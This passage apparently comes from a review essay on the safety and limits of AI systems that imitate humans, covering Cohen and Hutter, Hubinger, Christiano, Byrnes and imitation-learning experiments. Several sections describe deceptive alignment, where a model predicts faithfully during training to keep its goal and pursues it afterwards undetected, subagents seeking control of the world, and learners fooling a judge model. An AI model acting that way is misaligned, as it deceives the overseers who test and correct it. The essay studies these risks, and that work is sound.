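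Krueger was very uncertain how much the problem matters. He allowed that an approximate copy of human planning might be good enough, and that developers might rule out planners by restricting the kinds of model they train. When a reader suggested that an imitator indistinguishable from a human would not have this problem, he replied that he was worried about the imitators people might actually build in the coming decades.

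### Goals that thinking requires

Yudkowsky's earliest argument of this kind, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), was about a different sort of system, a proposed superintelligence that would only answer questions. Its supporters claimed that it would therefore need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what information to collect, how to tackle each problem, and which of countless possible answers to give. This takes powerful optimisation, even if the system only ever outputs answers. People overlook this because answering a question such as "what time is it?" doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

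Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitators. They argue that excellent prediction may require a "subagent", a part of the system that decides what to pay attention to, with accuracy as its goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, so the subagent would try to take control of humanity in order to predict better.

They first point out that "most goals" is a loose phrase. Taking over the world may help with long-term goals, but the subagent needs an accurate prediction within moments. Their main answer is that the subagent would have no reason to consider a takeover, because by Occam's razor it should believe that its choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. It could instead believe that its choices also change the state of a particular computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. That more complicated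 view fits its experience equally well, since none of its choices has ever had a visible effect outside the calculation while the calculation was running.

Cohen and Hutter reject the obvious objection that a system gets the more complicated view automatically, because predicting people already requires knowing a lot about Earth, computers included. They reply that this knowledge covers only what really happens there. To make a choice, the subagent has to compare actions that it mostly will not take, so it needs an additional rule for how each would change the machine's memory, which knowledge of physics cannot supply.

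Yudkowsky noted in a 2008 essay that a computer cannot avoid affecting its surroundings. A spinning hard drive shifts objects outside the room by the width of a neutron, and chaos can turn disturbances of that size into large ones. Cohen and Hutter's argument can accommodate this because it depends on what the subagent has had reason to learn. Engineers build computers so that such effects do not disturb their calculations, and a subagent that has never noticed the effects has no reason to look for a way to exploit them.

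This argument depends on the step from wanting an accurate prediction to wanting control of the world. Cohen and Hutter's answer defeats that step, or comes very close, for a model that learns from fixed recordings. Their answer is much weaker for a model that developers train on long tasks with tools and score on the outcome, because the effects of the model's choices on the outside world change its score. Training will therefore favour models that take those effects into account.

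Hubinger and colleagues take a related possibility more seriously. A capable predictor has to manage its own resources for thinking, and they want assurance that it will not come to treat the rest of the world as more of those resources. They also describe a danger that requires no desire for control. A predictor might search through many algorithms for one that solves part of its problem, and run one that turns out to have harmful aims. A well-meaning agent would try to avoid this because the result would be bad, but a pure predictor only outputs predictions and has no such concern. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers rely on models that reason in many small written steps, so that no single step is powerful enough to carry out such a search before anyone can check for it.

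Yudkowsky argued more briefly on Twitter in January 2023 that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics or working out the means to an end must have those abilities somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the part that reasons about means and ends will discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and so will do it.

Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting people only requires planning as humans do, which is fairly good but a little lazy, and does not involve seizing every available resource. They add that making a plan does not carry it out. Suppose the model simulates a pharmacist who is working out how to get more ifosfamide by phoning wholesalers. The planning routine takes in a goal, a set of possible actions and their expected effects, and it returns a list of calls to make without placing any of them. The routine would be dangerous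 if the actions it planned with were writing values into the computer's own memory, because its plan would then take effect as soon as it was finished. But simulating a pharmacist never requires planning with those actions.

This defeats the idea that an ability to plan is dangerous merely because a model has it. An imitator differs from a pure predictor in that software carries out what it writes, so a wholesaler will receive the simulated pharmacist's order. But the plan is still the pharmacist's, and it is about as dangerous as the pharmacist would be.

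The risk grows if further training repurposes a model's planning machinery. Hubinger and colleagues expect pre-trained models to have machinery for long-term planning, because they have to predict people who plan that way. Reinforcement learning might start from the prediction of one very helpful person and then strip away everything about that person except the planning. They think it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they suggest mixing in more pre-training or adding a KL penalty to keep it one.

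### Predicting well only during training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases in which a trained model is itself an optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In one form of this, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, the model represents the training objective and optimises for it only as a means to a different objective.

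An imitator of this kind would contain a subagent with its own long-term goal and control over the network's output. The subagent would understand that it runs on a machine on Earth, that training changes the network's weights to make human actions more probable, and that its outputs will affect the world after training. It would therefore predict people faithfully during training to preserve its weights and goal, then pursue that goal afterwards. A hospital that tested such a model on held-out transcripts would not detect the subagent.

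Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper argues only that deceptive alignment could happen, and that its examples are reinforcement learning agents. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarises a stronger claim that others have made since, that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, will probably produce deception in any sufficiently intelligent AI. The argument is that genuine alignment requires very specific goals, whereas a model with almost any long-term goal would benefit from pretending to be aligned.

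Cohen and Hutter argue against the version for imitators on the grounds that the subagent would have no use for the beliefs the story gives it. The subagent exists only because it helps the network make accurate predictions. To do this, it can treat its world as ending when the current prediction is complete, and it needs no belief about which part of the universe it is.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Some part of the network has to calculate what a person would do, and during training the subagent only has to approve the result every time. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, so training would put the subagent's weights to better use, for example in spotting exceptions. The subagent could not steer this process, because each update changes a great many weights and it has only one safe choice. If it shared weights with the part that imitates, its function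 would probably wear away. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to recognise the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings, and that gradually loses its skill with audio if training continues with pictures alone. They do not consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

Hubinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by a different argument. They call the case for deception "substantially weaker" for models trained to predict. That case depends on the intended goal being complicated, so that a model can be much simpler if it has a simple goal of its own and works out what its trainers want as it goes along. For a system with a perfect picture of the world, "predict the next token" is a very simple goal, while "satisfy human preferences" is still complicated, so deception does little to simplify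 a model trained to predict. Pre-training also gives a model little reason to understand its own situation and does not directly encourage it to care about the future.

Hubinger and colleagues add the condition that a model needs some idea of where its data come from, which they call its "camera". In the pharmacy, a model could predict what a human pharmacist would type next, or whatever will appear next in the file, even if a machine or an intruder puts it there. The two have always coincided, so the transcripts fit both equally well, and a model needs extra detail to single out the first. A deceptive model does not need that detail, because it can work out at the time which interpretation serves its goal. Developers could reduce the risk by collecting data as straightforwardly as possible. Hubinger and colleagues also expect that a model will eventually predict better if it understands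 its own situation, for instance when the training data include text by other AIs or by the model itself.

The whole argument depends on whether a long-term goal can form and survive in a network that developers train only to predict. Cohen and Hutter's points make this less likely but don't rule it out. Their point about beliefs is the weaker one, because the human record now contains a great deal about how companies train and deploy language models. A model will learn these facts to predict that text, whether or not a subagent needs them. The point about the rock is stronger, because it holds whatever the subagent believes. Testing could also miss the problem. If a hospital asks a model what a pharmacist would do in a shortage that has never happened, it has no true answer to compare with the model's, so a deceptive model could seriously mislead the hospital without being caught.

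### Manipulative beings inside an explanation

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some explanations describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might suspect that predictors elsewhere are simulating them. They could then broadcast data that match what such a predictor observes, but include a false prediction when it would lead someone to build an AI that serves their interests. Christiano considers this possible but unlikely in the systems people will build.

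Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are superfluous. To reproduce the data, the beings would have to pick out our world from all the worlds worth manipulating, and then the place on Earth where the data come from. An explanation that specifies the same world and place without any beings is simpler. Every additional bit of description halves an explanation's weight, so if including the beings adds 30 bits, that explanation gets about a billionth of the weight of the simpler one.

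*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, explains why the beings might carry a smaller complexity penalty than that. The ideal predictor has no built-in expectation that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so its data could just as well come from the inside of a star. Beings who care only about influencing decision-makers would explain why the data come from an inhabited planet, and this could offset much of the penalty for their complexity. The author still guesses that the argument fails in practice, because it needs a simple universe where life evolves quickly, and inhabitants with vast computing power who care a great deal about influencing other universes.

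Nobody knows how to calculate the actual penalty for including the beings in a hypothesis, so Cohen and Hutter's answer makes Christiano's scenario less probable but doesn't rule it out. The scenario is also very different from how any language model is trained, because gradient descent adjusts the weights of one network and never compares all possible universes.

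## The view that imitation cannot go far beyond the human record

Cohen, Hutter and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an extremely capable imitator of humans would be safe, but Byrnes doubts that imitation alone can produce one. In his March 2026 essay on continual learning, he argues that a model can learn by imitation what people know, but not how they come to understand things nobody understood before.

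Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean lasting growth in knowledge and skill through changes to the system itself while it works. His examples are the Atari-playing agents of 2013, the board-game program AlphaZero and the human brain. They all keep adjusting their own connections as they act, and can work out things that nobody has shown them. Byrnes thinks AI developers often use the term for the much smaller problem of keeping track of information, which they hope to solve with longer contexts or better notes. He replies that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the job of a 35-year-old expert without living through the twenty years in between.

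### A frozen model of a learner

His main example is a deep Q-network learning to play Breakout, the Atari game in which a bat and ball knock out a wall of bricks. For each possible move, the network estimates Q, the total reward it can expect from then on. In simplified form, it learns by correcting that estimate after every move:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the move, r the reward that followed, and s′ the situation the move led to. The number γ makes later rewards count a little less, and η sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the network's earlier prediction of reward and the updated prediction based on r and s′. The network starts with random moves and becomes good at the game by making these corrections repeatedly.

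Suppose a transformer is trained on a million steps of this to predict each next move. A developer then freezes its weights and lets it play by its own predictions. Byrnes says that, even with every move in its context, the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of playing far better than the network ever did in those million steps.

He accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing would continue the learning. This is the predictor from Christiano's argument, and one of the computable explanations it considers is the program for the Q-network, including its learning rule. If that program is K bits long, the predictor gives it a starting weight of about 2^−K, so the predictor's total penalty on the recording can exceed the program's by only about K bits. For a program of 100,000 bits and a recording of a million moves, that is at most about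 a tenth of a bit per move. A program that learned for a million steps and then stopped would need extra code specifying when to stop, so it would get less weight. The predictor would therefore predict that the learning continues.

Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, limited to the functions its layers can compute, and finds whichever comes closest to the Q-network's behaviour. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps lead to is to carry them out, actually changing the weights. A developer who does that is running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it. Byrnes allows that a frozen model can reproduce a small number of learning steps. He suggests that future language models might match what a sealed group of human geniuses would achieve in one minute, but not what they would achieve in a hundred years.

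One commenter noted that a transformer with D layers can carry out only on the order of D successive steps of gradient descent each time it computes a token, however long its context is. A model with 100 layers thus falls far short of a million updates. The commenter added that this limit holds however the weights were trained, so it isn't specific to imitation. Byrnes agrees that his claim extends to models trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. His argument is therefore mainly about frozen models. It applies to imitators because, once the recordings run out, imitative learning provides no rule for changing the weights further.

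Byrnes's human example is Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating Joe both before and after that month. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines a model that has read the diaries of a thousand such learners. It would know category theory and all the usual misunderstandings of beginners, but he doesn't think it would have learned how to make sense of a new subject in a way that would let it develop a field nobody has invented.

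A reader objected that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of expert programming, since a person doing that work has to learn their way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do it without learning anything new, by recombining what they already knew. That is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because almost any success can be explained afterwards as recombination. A fair test needs a subject whose concepts are known to be missing from the training data.

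### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes proposes an experiment in which a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. After training, the developer puts linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and asks hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail and could not develop the subject further. Nobody had run this experiment when he wrote, though researchers have trained models only on old text for related purposes.

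Byrnes's reasoning starts from how a transformer processes text. It chooses each token by running the context once through its layers, which is called a forward pass. The concepts of linear algebra build on each other, and someone who has never heard of a matrix can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors. A student can learn the subject in a few weeks because her brain changes as she reads. The model's weights stay the same, so it must work out the whole subject again in every pass. If the student could send her notes back in time to her earlier self, she would still need weeks to understand them. Byrnes thinks a model's notes to itself have the same weakness.

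The most developed reply was that written reasoning removes the limit on successive steps. Within one pass, information can only move from earlier layers to later ones, but each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform up to a million successive steps. Another reader noted that each token carries little information from one pass to the next. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, whereas the model's internal state at each layer is thousands of numbers.

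Byrnes replied that anything the model writes is just more textbook material. If it writes that a matrix can be thought of as a linear transformation, the books in its context probably already include that statement. He believes no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra. His opponent thought such a text might exist for some future model, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, detect when one had failed, and try another.

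The same commenter argued that stored activations can substitute for updated weights. As a transformer processes text, it saves intermediate results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. Once the model has written a clear description of a matrix, the results saved at the final full stop might contain the whole concept for later use. Byrnes objected that a layer can use only what earlier layers produced, so the first layers processing a new token can use only the little that the first layers computed from the old text. The commenter accepted this restriction and agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but still thought that models could learn to form useful concepts in their early layers.

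Others proposed to keep what was learned in a database. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who is given the contents of a thousand textbooks and has to design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Grog looks up a rule about eye safety but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a beam diameter is. The facts are useful only to someone who has spent years learning optics.

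Byrnes doesn't dispute that a frozen model with a long enough context could in principle carry out any calculation by following the rules of a simple computer, without understanding what it was computing. The disagreement is about efficiency, which neither side has measured. His indirect evidence is that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, and that some people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas. The spending shows that the data are valuable but not that they are irreplaceable, and the reports predate the AI proofs of autumn 2026.

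Another way to carry learning forward is to have a model write notes and retrieve them when needed, then later train it to respond as if the notes were still in its context. This training does change the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reviews this and related methods. Neural networks used to lose old skills when they learned new ones, but this happens much less in large pre-trained models. They remain weak at cumulative learning, in which each subject makes the next one easier, as it does for a mathematician. The review leaves open whether combining such methods will be enough. Byrnes would count training on notes as true continual learning, because a program keeps updating the weights, but he doubts that a closed group of models could give itself useful new concepts this way.

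Continual learning may also matter less than Byrnes thinks. The review points out that a language model might learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does and still have new insights. Byrnes's main opponent in the discussion similarly suspected that AI could automate AI research with existing concepts from statistics, computing and machine learning. If so, a system could go well beyond the human record without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

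### Imitating a learning algorithm

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment close to the Breakout example. The researchers ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved all its attempts, from the first clumsy ones to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a stretch of history covering several attempts. Because the recorded play kept getting better, accurate prediction required the transformer to output slightly better play than it saw in its context. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the transformer new tasks.

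In a set of tasks called Dark Room, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid. In another set, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The frozen transformer improved from attempt to attempt until its play was nearly optimal, while a transformer trained only on experts' runs mostly failed to learn. When Laskin and colleagues filled the frozen transformer's context with poor play from a partly trained agent, it soon did better than that agent. Near-optimal learning appeared only when the context was long enough to hold two to four attempts.

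*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is, so a transformer can do well without a general method of learning if it follows the rule "go back to where you last got a reward, and otherwise wander". This would also explain why the transformer trained on experts failed, since experts always reach the goal and their records never show what to do after a failure. The critic would have been impressed if a model trained on Dark Room had learned a really different task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes.

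One of the DeepMind experiments is harder to explain as memory of particular goals. In it, a transformer chose among ten slot machines. The odd-numbered machines nearly always paid best in training, but the even-numbered ones did in the test. The transformer still learned almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated. But here, too, a short rule such as "explore, then repeat what paid" is enough to do fairly well.

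Byrnes relies on this critique and goes further, arguing that nobody has shown in-context reinforcement learning to exist, at least in the sense that matters, because the experiments don't show whether a model has learned how to learn or has only learned the task from a teacher. Suppose you watch a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game boss, and then beat it yourself in two. You have learned how to beat that boss, but your speed doesn't show that you have become a better learner. The DeepMind transformer also learned its tasks faster than the original algorithm, but the training histories it learned from had continued until the algorithm found the best strategy. The transformer's final performance was slightly lower than the algorithm's.

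As a better test, he suggests cutting off the recordings while the teacher is still improving, then seeing whether the frozen student goes on to reach the level the teacher would have reached. The histories in the DeepMind experiments ran to the end, so their results cannot show whether it would.

A piece of mathematics helps to explain why the experiments are ambiguous. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show that the best possible imitator of a learning algorithm chooses actions according to

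P(action | history) = Σ P(task | history) × P(action | history, task)

The sum covers every task in the training distribution. The imitator works out which task it probably faces, then acts as the original algorithm would on that task. On a new task from the same distribution, recognising the task can produce the same behaviour as learning it. But the formula doesn't determine what the imitator will do on a task that has zero probability in that distribution, just as the coverage bound sets no limit when a situation never occurs in the record.

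Ma and colleagues also tested whether a frozen model can carry learning forward beyond the length of its context. Their model compresses older experience into a small memory that it keeps updating. It played slot machines, was interrupted by a series of meaningless events, and then played the same machines again. The model was trained with interruptions of 50 steps, but it still retained what it had learned when the interruptions lasted 200. A transformer whose context was long enough for the training runs did much worse on the longer interruptions. In a smaller test, a commenter on Byrnes's essay found that a recurrent network trained to imitate 50 steps of learning on slot machines kept learning until step 100.

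Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough memory could in principle store another learner's weights there and update them. He doesn't believe that training would find this solution for a large-scale learner, or that it would run with a reasonable amount of compute. Training does find something similar for very small problems. Liang and Lai (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* that a simple transformer block can carry out standard reinforcement learning updates on the data in its context. They also prove that training it to mimic a teacher leads to the right weights, provided the training problems are varied enough and the weights start close to a solution. In their experiments, the trained models had the predicted structure and performed well on new, randomly generated problems.

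Larger experiments have been less encouraging about algorithm distillation. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) report in *Vintix II* that an earlier attempt to extend it to many kinds of task did well on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. They instead trained a model to look at imperfect play and predict what an expert would have done. They trained it on 209 tasks, from robot control to heating systems, and tested it on 46 new ones with some expert play in its context. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert 100, it scored between 78 and 102 in four of the ten areas. This is a good result for imitation in unfamiliar tasks, but the model had an expert to copy each time, and it rarely needs to outdo the expert to score well on this scale.

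Byrnes is therefore too dismissive of this research if he means that a frozen model can never acquire a rule for learning, because it can do so for slot machines and small random problems. His case is much stronger on scale. Inventing a new science is far harder than solving these problems, and the experiments do not yet show a frozen model that keeps improving long after its teacher's record ends.

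### Imitation or consequentialist search

In the February essay, Byrnes combines this limit with his account of where abilities come from. He argues that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never work things out far beyond the human record and will never become superintelligent. Someone might change them so that they can, but he thinks this would require the full power of consequentialist search, and the models would then lose the safety that imitation gave them. Another kind of AI might reach superintelligence first, but he expects it to depend on consequentialist search too.

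He regards such search as ruthless by default. An AI that starts with "it's good if the human is happy" may come to maximise the probability that the human is happy, for instance by drugging them. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". In the pharmacy, an imitator would not end the ifosfamide shortage by inventing a new way to make the drug. A planner might invent one, but it might also find that falsely reporting contamination at another hospital frees up more vials.

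Byrnes supports the second half of this either-or with another thought experiment. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. For the box to contain new sciences, there must have been some way of selecting which of the models' ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right, he argues, their errors would build up until the whole system produced nonsense, so the selection must depend on what works. As the new material accumulates, it outweighs the human record from which the models got their good conduct.

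He expects the first possibility. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from 2025, he says that language models will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", though he adds that he could be wrong. He expects an AI that learns as the human cortex does to get there instead. His evidence is that one brain design, hardly changed since the Stone Age, has invented farming, science and computers without help from anything cleverer. He guesses that such an AI could learn from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. If that is right, the safety of imitators will offer little protection, because a great many people will be able to build the cortex-like kind.

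People are consequentialist enough to build a civilisation, but most are not ruthless, because they have social instincts. A commenter on the February essay therefore asked whether a model could learn by imitation whatever process people use to invent things, including the social instincts. This is a serious challenge to Byrnes's dichotomy, because such a system would search for actions that work, as in his second case, but the goals and scruples guiding the search would come from the human record.

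Byrnes answered that models can imitate Joe before and after his month of study, but not the change between them. His objection concerns what the system could achieve and doesn't show that it would be unsafe. If he is wrong about the limit, the commenter's option remains available. He concedes something similar about another proposal, in which a model thinks for a long time, writes down its best conclusions, and learns from them. He expects the model to become increasingly confident in its mistakes, but says that if it did reach superintelligence, that might be good news compared with what he expects.

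A second commenter suggested that a model could judge its new ideas by its existing values, and that developers could keep training its character as it learned. People do something like this when they notice that a goal no longer fits what they care about. Byrnes replied that such training works because the words "I will be honest" usually come before honest behaviour in the human record. The further a model's weights move from what they learned from that record, the less reason there is to expect honest behaviour to follow those words. If the judge were instead a fixed copy of the original model, a strong enough learner would find ways to fool it.

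These are reasons to expect trouble, but they do not exclude a third case. Byrnes says that evolution gave humans social instincts that keep them from being ruthless, and that a way to do the same for AI "probably exists", though nobody knows it yet. His either-or is best read as a forecast of what will happen if developers don't find it. The sealed box also leaves some room between "whatever seems right" and ruthless pursuit of a result. A proof checker selects ideas by whether they work, but it does not reward deceiving a wholesaler or taking over a laboratory. Byrnes notes that people did mathematics long before they had proof checkers, so these programs can't fully explain human progress. But they do show that ideas to learn from can be selected strictly by results without rewarding every way of getting those results.

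The commenter who proposed imitating social instincts thought that language models with reinforcement learning and better memory could probably populate the box, but that developers would most likely make them ruthless by accident.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for a similar limit on different grounds. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they credit imitation with giving language models their remarkable breadth, but predict that the next generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that developers can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

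Their concern is what the record contains, whereas Byrnes's is what a frozen model can do with it. With unlimited computing, the ideal predictor could learn from the record how chemists think and continue their work, so Byrnes's limit would not apply. But if it were asked for a new way to make ifosfamide, it could name the reaction that a brilliant chemist would try next and might still be unable to predict whether the reaction works, because nobody has yet run the experiment.

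Sutton also defends the related big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and the agent must keep correcting it. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and considers the loss of old skills during new learning "totally curable". In a July 2026 talk, covered by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he described an agent that would start with only actions, observations and rewards, as a baby might, and set itself problems to solve. He said he could not build it yet and that general AI might take five, ten or even twenty years.

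Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Investors take the idea seriously, and the company was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Byrnes agrees with Sutton and Silver that such methods can achieve what imitation can't, and he finds their programme alarming for that reason. He has argued that the plan in the 2025 paper doesn't solve the problem of making such an agent safe.

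The need for experience does not by itself rule out imitation. An imitator with access to a laboratory can order the experiment a chemist would order, read the result, and continue as the chemist would. It then has an observation that was not in the human record, without having learned from any reward. How far it could get depends on how many such observations it can absorb before it needs new concepts, which is where Byrnes's point about frozen weights applies.

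## Whether an imitator can do better than the people it learned from

Byrnes's limit concerns ideas far beyond the human record, so an imitator could outdo all its demonstrators and still be far from it. The systems in this section learned their tasks only by imitation, so reinforcement learning on the task cannot explain why any of them does better than its demonstrators.

### Averaging out errors

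Suppose that, of the many chess players who reached a certain position, 40% chose the best move and 10% chose each of six bad ones. An imitator that samples from these probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time, the same as the players. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 73%, and always taking the most likely move raises it to 100%. This works when the best move is the most popular choice, even if most players choose a bad one.

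Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model could play chess better than the players it imitated. They trained three models on games from the chess website Lichess, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model received the games as strings of characters, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. It then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of around 1500, though the 1000 model was nearer 1450. A player rated 1450 should score about 93% against an opponent rated 1000.

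The low temperature is essential. Zhang and colleagues prove that plain sampling never beats the best demonstrator if every demonstrator is equally likely to have faced each situation. The model's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so

expected score of the imitator = average of the players' expected scores ≤ expected score of the best player

They also prove that a low temperature can help even when there is only one demonstrator. If a player knows the right move but sometimes plays at random, an imitator can leave out the random moves and beat that player.

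Most of the gain in the chess experiment came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's evaluations, lowering the temperature improved the 1000 model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

After about move 15, almost every game is unique, so no group of players has faced the same position. The model has to estimate which moves such a group would have chosen, based on how people played in similar positions. Its high rating is therefore also evidence that an imitator can handle new combinations of familiar elements.

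The 1500 model did no better than its best demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' choices were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less when the data included stronger players. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who blunders at random, but a 1500 player is not just a 2000 player with random blunders and probably makes many of the same mistakes as other 1500 players.

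When people share an error, a model that imitates them makes it more often at a low temperature. Suppose half the players choose the same bad move and 40% find the best one. Sampling from their moves finds the best one 40% of the time, but always picking the most likely move never does. In the Lebanese survey, nearly all the pharmacists thought alternative drugs were an effective response to shortages. If they are wrong about one of those drugs, a pharmacy model at low temperature will recommend it every time.

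The same arithmetic applies to benign conduct. If 5% of pharmacists exaggerate their number of patients to a wholesaler, an imitator sampled at a low temperature will almost never do so, but if 60% do, it will almost always exaggerate.

Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors" and see no evidence in it that a model could devise a solution beyond a human expert's ability.

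### Combining what different people knew

People often share misconceptions about subjects outside their own field, so a vote among everyone who has written about the chemotherapy drug ifosfamide might give the wrong answer. An imitator can still do well if the people who know a subject are the ones who write about it most.

Suppose a pharmacist and an oncologist are each right 90% of the time about their own field and 10% of the time about the other's, so each is right half the time overall. If both write equally often about both fields, an imitator that samples is also right half the time. But if each writes 90% of the text about their own field, the imitator is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in either field. It then beats both of them overall without a change in temperature. The proof about plain sampling does not rule this out, because the two no longer contribute equally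 to each subject.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "skill selection" to mean following whichever expert is better on each question, and "skill denoising" to mean averaging out the experts' errors. They prove that with two experts, a faithful imitator can beat both only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to have written more about it.

To test both, the researchers built an imaginary world by taking a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replacing the names with invented ones. This ensured that the facts could not have been in any language model's training data. Simulated experts, who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the paragraphs and had it complete statements of fact.

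A model trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of the questions correctly at low temperature when the experts' errors were independent. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. In the test of skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas, and each expert knew as little as 1% of the whole. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. The human record meets this condition less well, because many people write at length about things they don't understand.

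In both cases, at least one person could have given the right answer. Abreu and colleagues use the term skill generalization for questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a buyer may know which factory makes an ingredient of a drug, and an engineer may know which river supplies that factory with water. Neither can say which river the drug depends on, but someone who had read both their notes could.

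The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 demonstrations in which one expert combined two facts from their own area. They then asked it to combine facts that belonged to different experts. It got 34% right, against 20% for simple guesses based on which names and relations often occur together. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised this to 37%. The model knew nearly all the single facts, so most of its failures came from failing to combine them.

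Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step, such as the name of the factory, before answering. Writing out the step splits a question that nobody could answer into two that people could answer separately. An imitator can build a long argument this way even if no one person could have written all of it, as long as each step resembles one that someone in the record took.

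These questions never occurred in the training data, so the coverage bound gives no reason to expect any success on them. The model still generalised to them, though quite unreliably at first. Training on more examples of people combining facts kept improving its accuracy.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out "skill discovery". A combination of known facts may be new and valuable, but people had already found the facts themselves.

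### Learning how to find things out

An imitator could do better than the people it learned from if it learned how they discover facts. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) whether a system could become a scientist by reading about past experiments and then doing its own.

Their simplest test has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. The program draws a new set of links for every game. The player first has five moves to explore. Each move sets one variable to a high or low value and shows what happens to the rest. The program then names one variable for the player to make as large as possible.

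The researchers recorded an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out the links from the results, and made the best final move. They trained a small transformer to predict the expert's actions. In every training game, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test games, D was part of the strongest route to E, and the transformer had to discover that route by its own experiments and use it.

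The imitator earned close to the highest possible reward. A crude rule, such as repeating whichever move had made E largest, could also do fairly well in this game, but the imitator's final moves matched the expert's more often than they matched this rule or any of three others, two of which relied only on correlations.

In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each game, and the player could see which ones. The expert experimented on those five and ignored the rest. The imitator did the same with sets of five that had never appeared together in training.

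This works because the method stays the same even when the answer is new. An imitator can copy the routine of setting each variable in turn without knowing what it will find. Once it has tried each variable, the results are in its context, and it has the same information the expert would have had.

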